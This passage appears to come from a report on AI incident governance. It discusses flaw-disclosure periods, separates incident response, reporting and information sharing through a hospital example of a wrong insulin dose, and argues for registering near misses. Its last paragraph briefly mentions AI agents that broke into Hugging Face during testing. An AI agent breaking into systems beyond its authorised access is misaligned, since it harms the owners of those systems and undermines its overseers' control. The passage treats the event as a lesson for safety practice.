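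People who find a flaw usually want to publish it. The Forum's reporting tiers allow wider sharing once the developer has fixed the flaw, or after a set period such as 12 months. Twelve months is a long time in a field where developers replace their models every few months. A shorter period would put more pressure on slow developers but leave less time for difficult repairs.

The May brief separates three activities that organisations often confuse. Suppose a wrong dose appears on the screen despite the new rule, and the nurse notices it before giving the injection. *Incident response* is what the hospital does immediately. The manager switches off answers about insulin and saves the transcript. *Incident reporting* is a formal notice to an authority about an event that meets a set definition. Some frontier developers have a legal duty to report (see the previous section), and the hospital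 may have its own duties under patient-safety rules. *Information sharing* is the continuing exchange of lessons, for instance with the supplier and other hospitals that use the same product.

Nobody was hurt, so the event may not meet the definition for a formal report. The Forum thinks voluntary sharing suits such near misses better, because very broad reporting duties would bury the serious reports under trivial ones. It also warns against deadlines so short that a company has to explain an incident before understanding it. The Forum's members would have to file these reports, so they have an interest in narrow definitions and long deadlines. A regulator can largely solve the deadline problem by asking for a brief notice within days and a full analysis later.

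Near misses belong in the organisation's own register, whatever the law requires. OpenAI, for example, had an alert before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Recording such an alert as an open finding with a named owner gives the organisation a better chance of understanding it before the next test begins.
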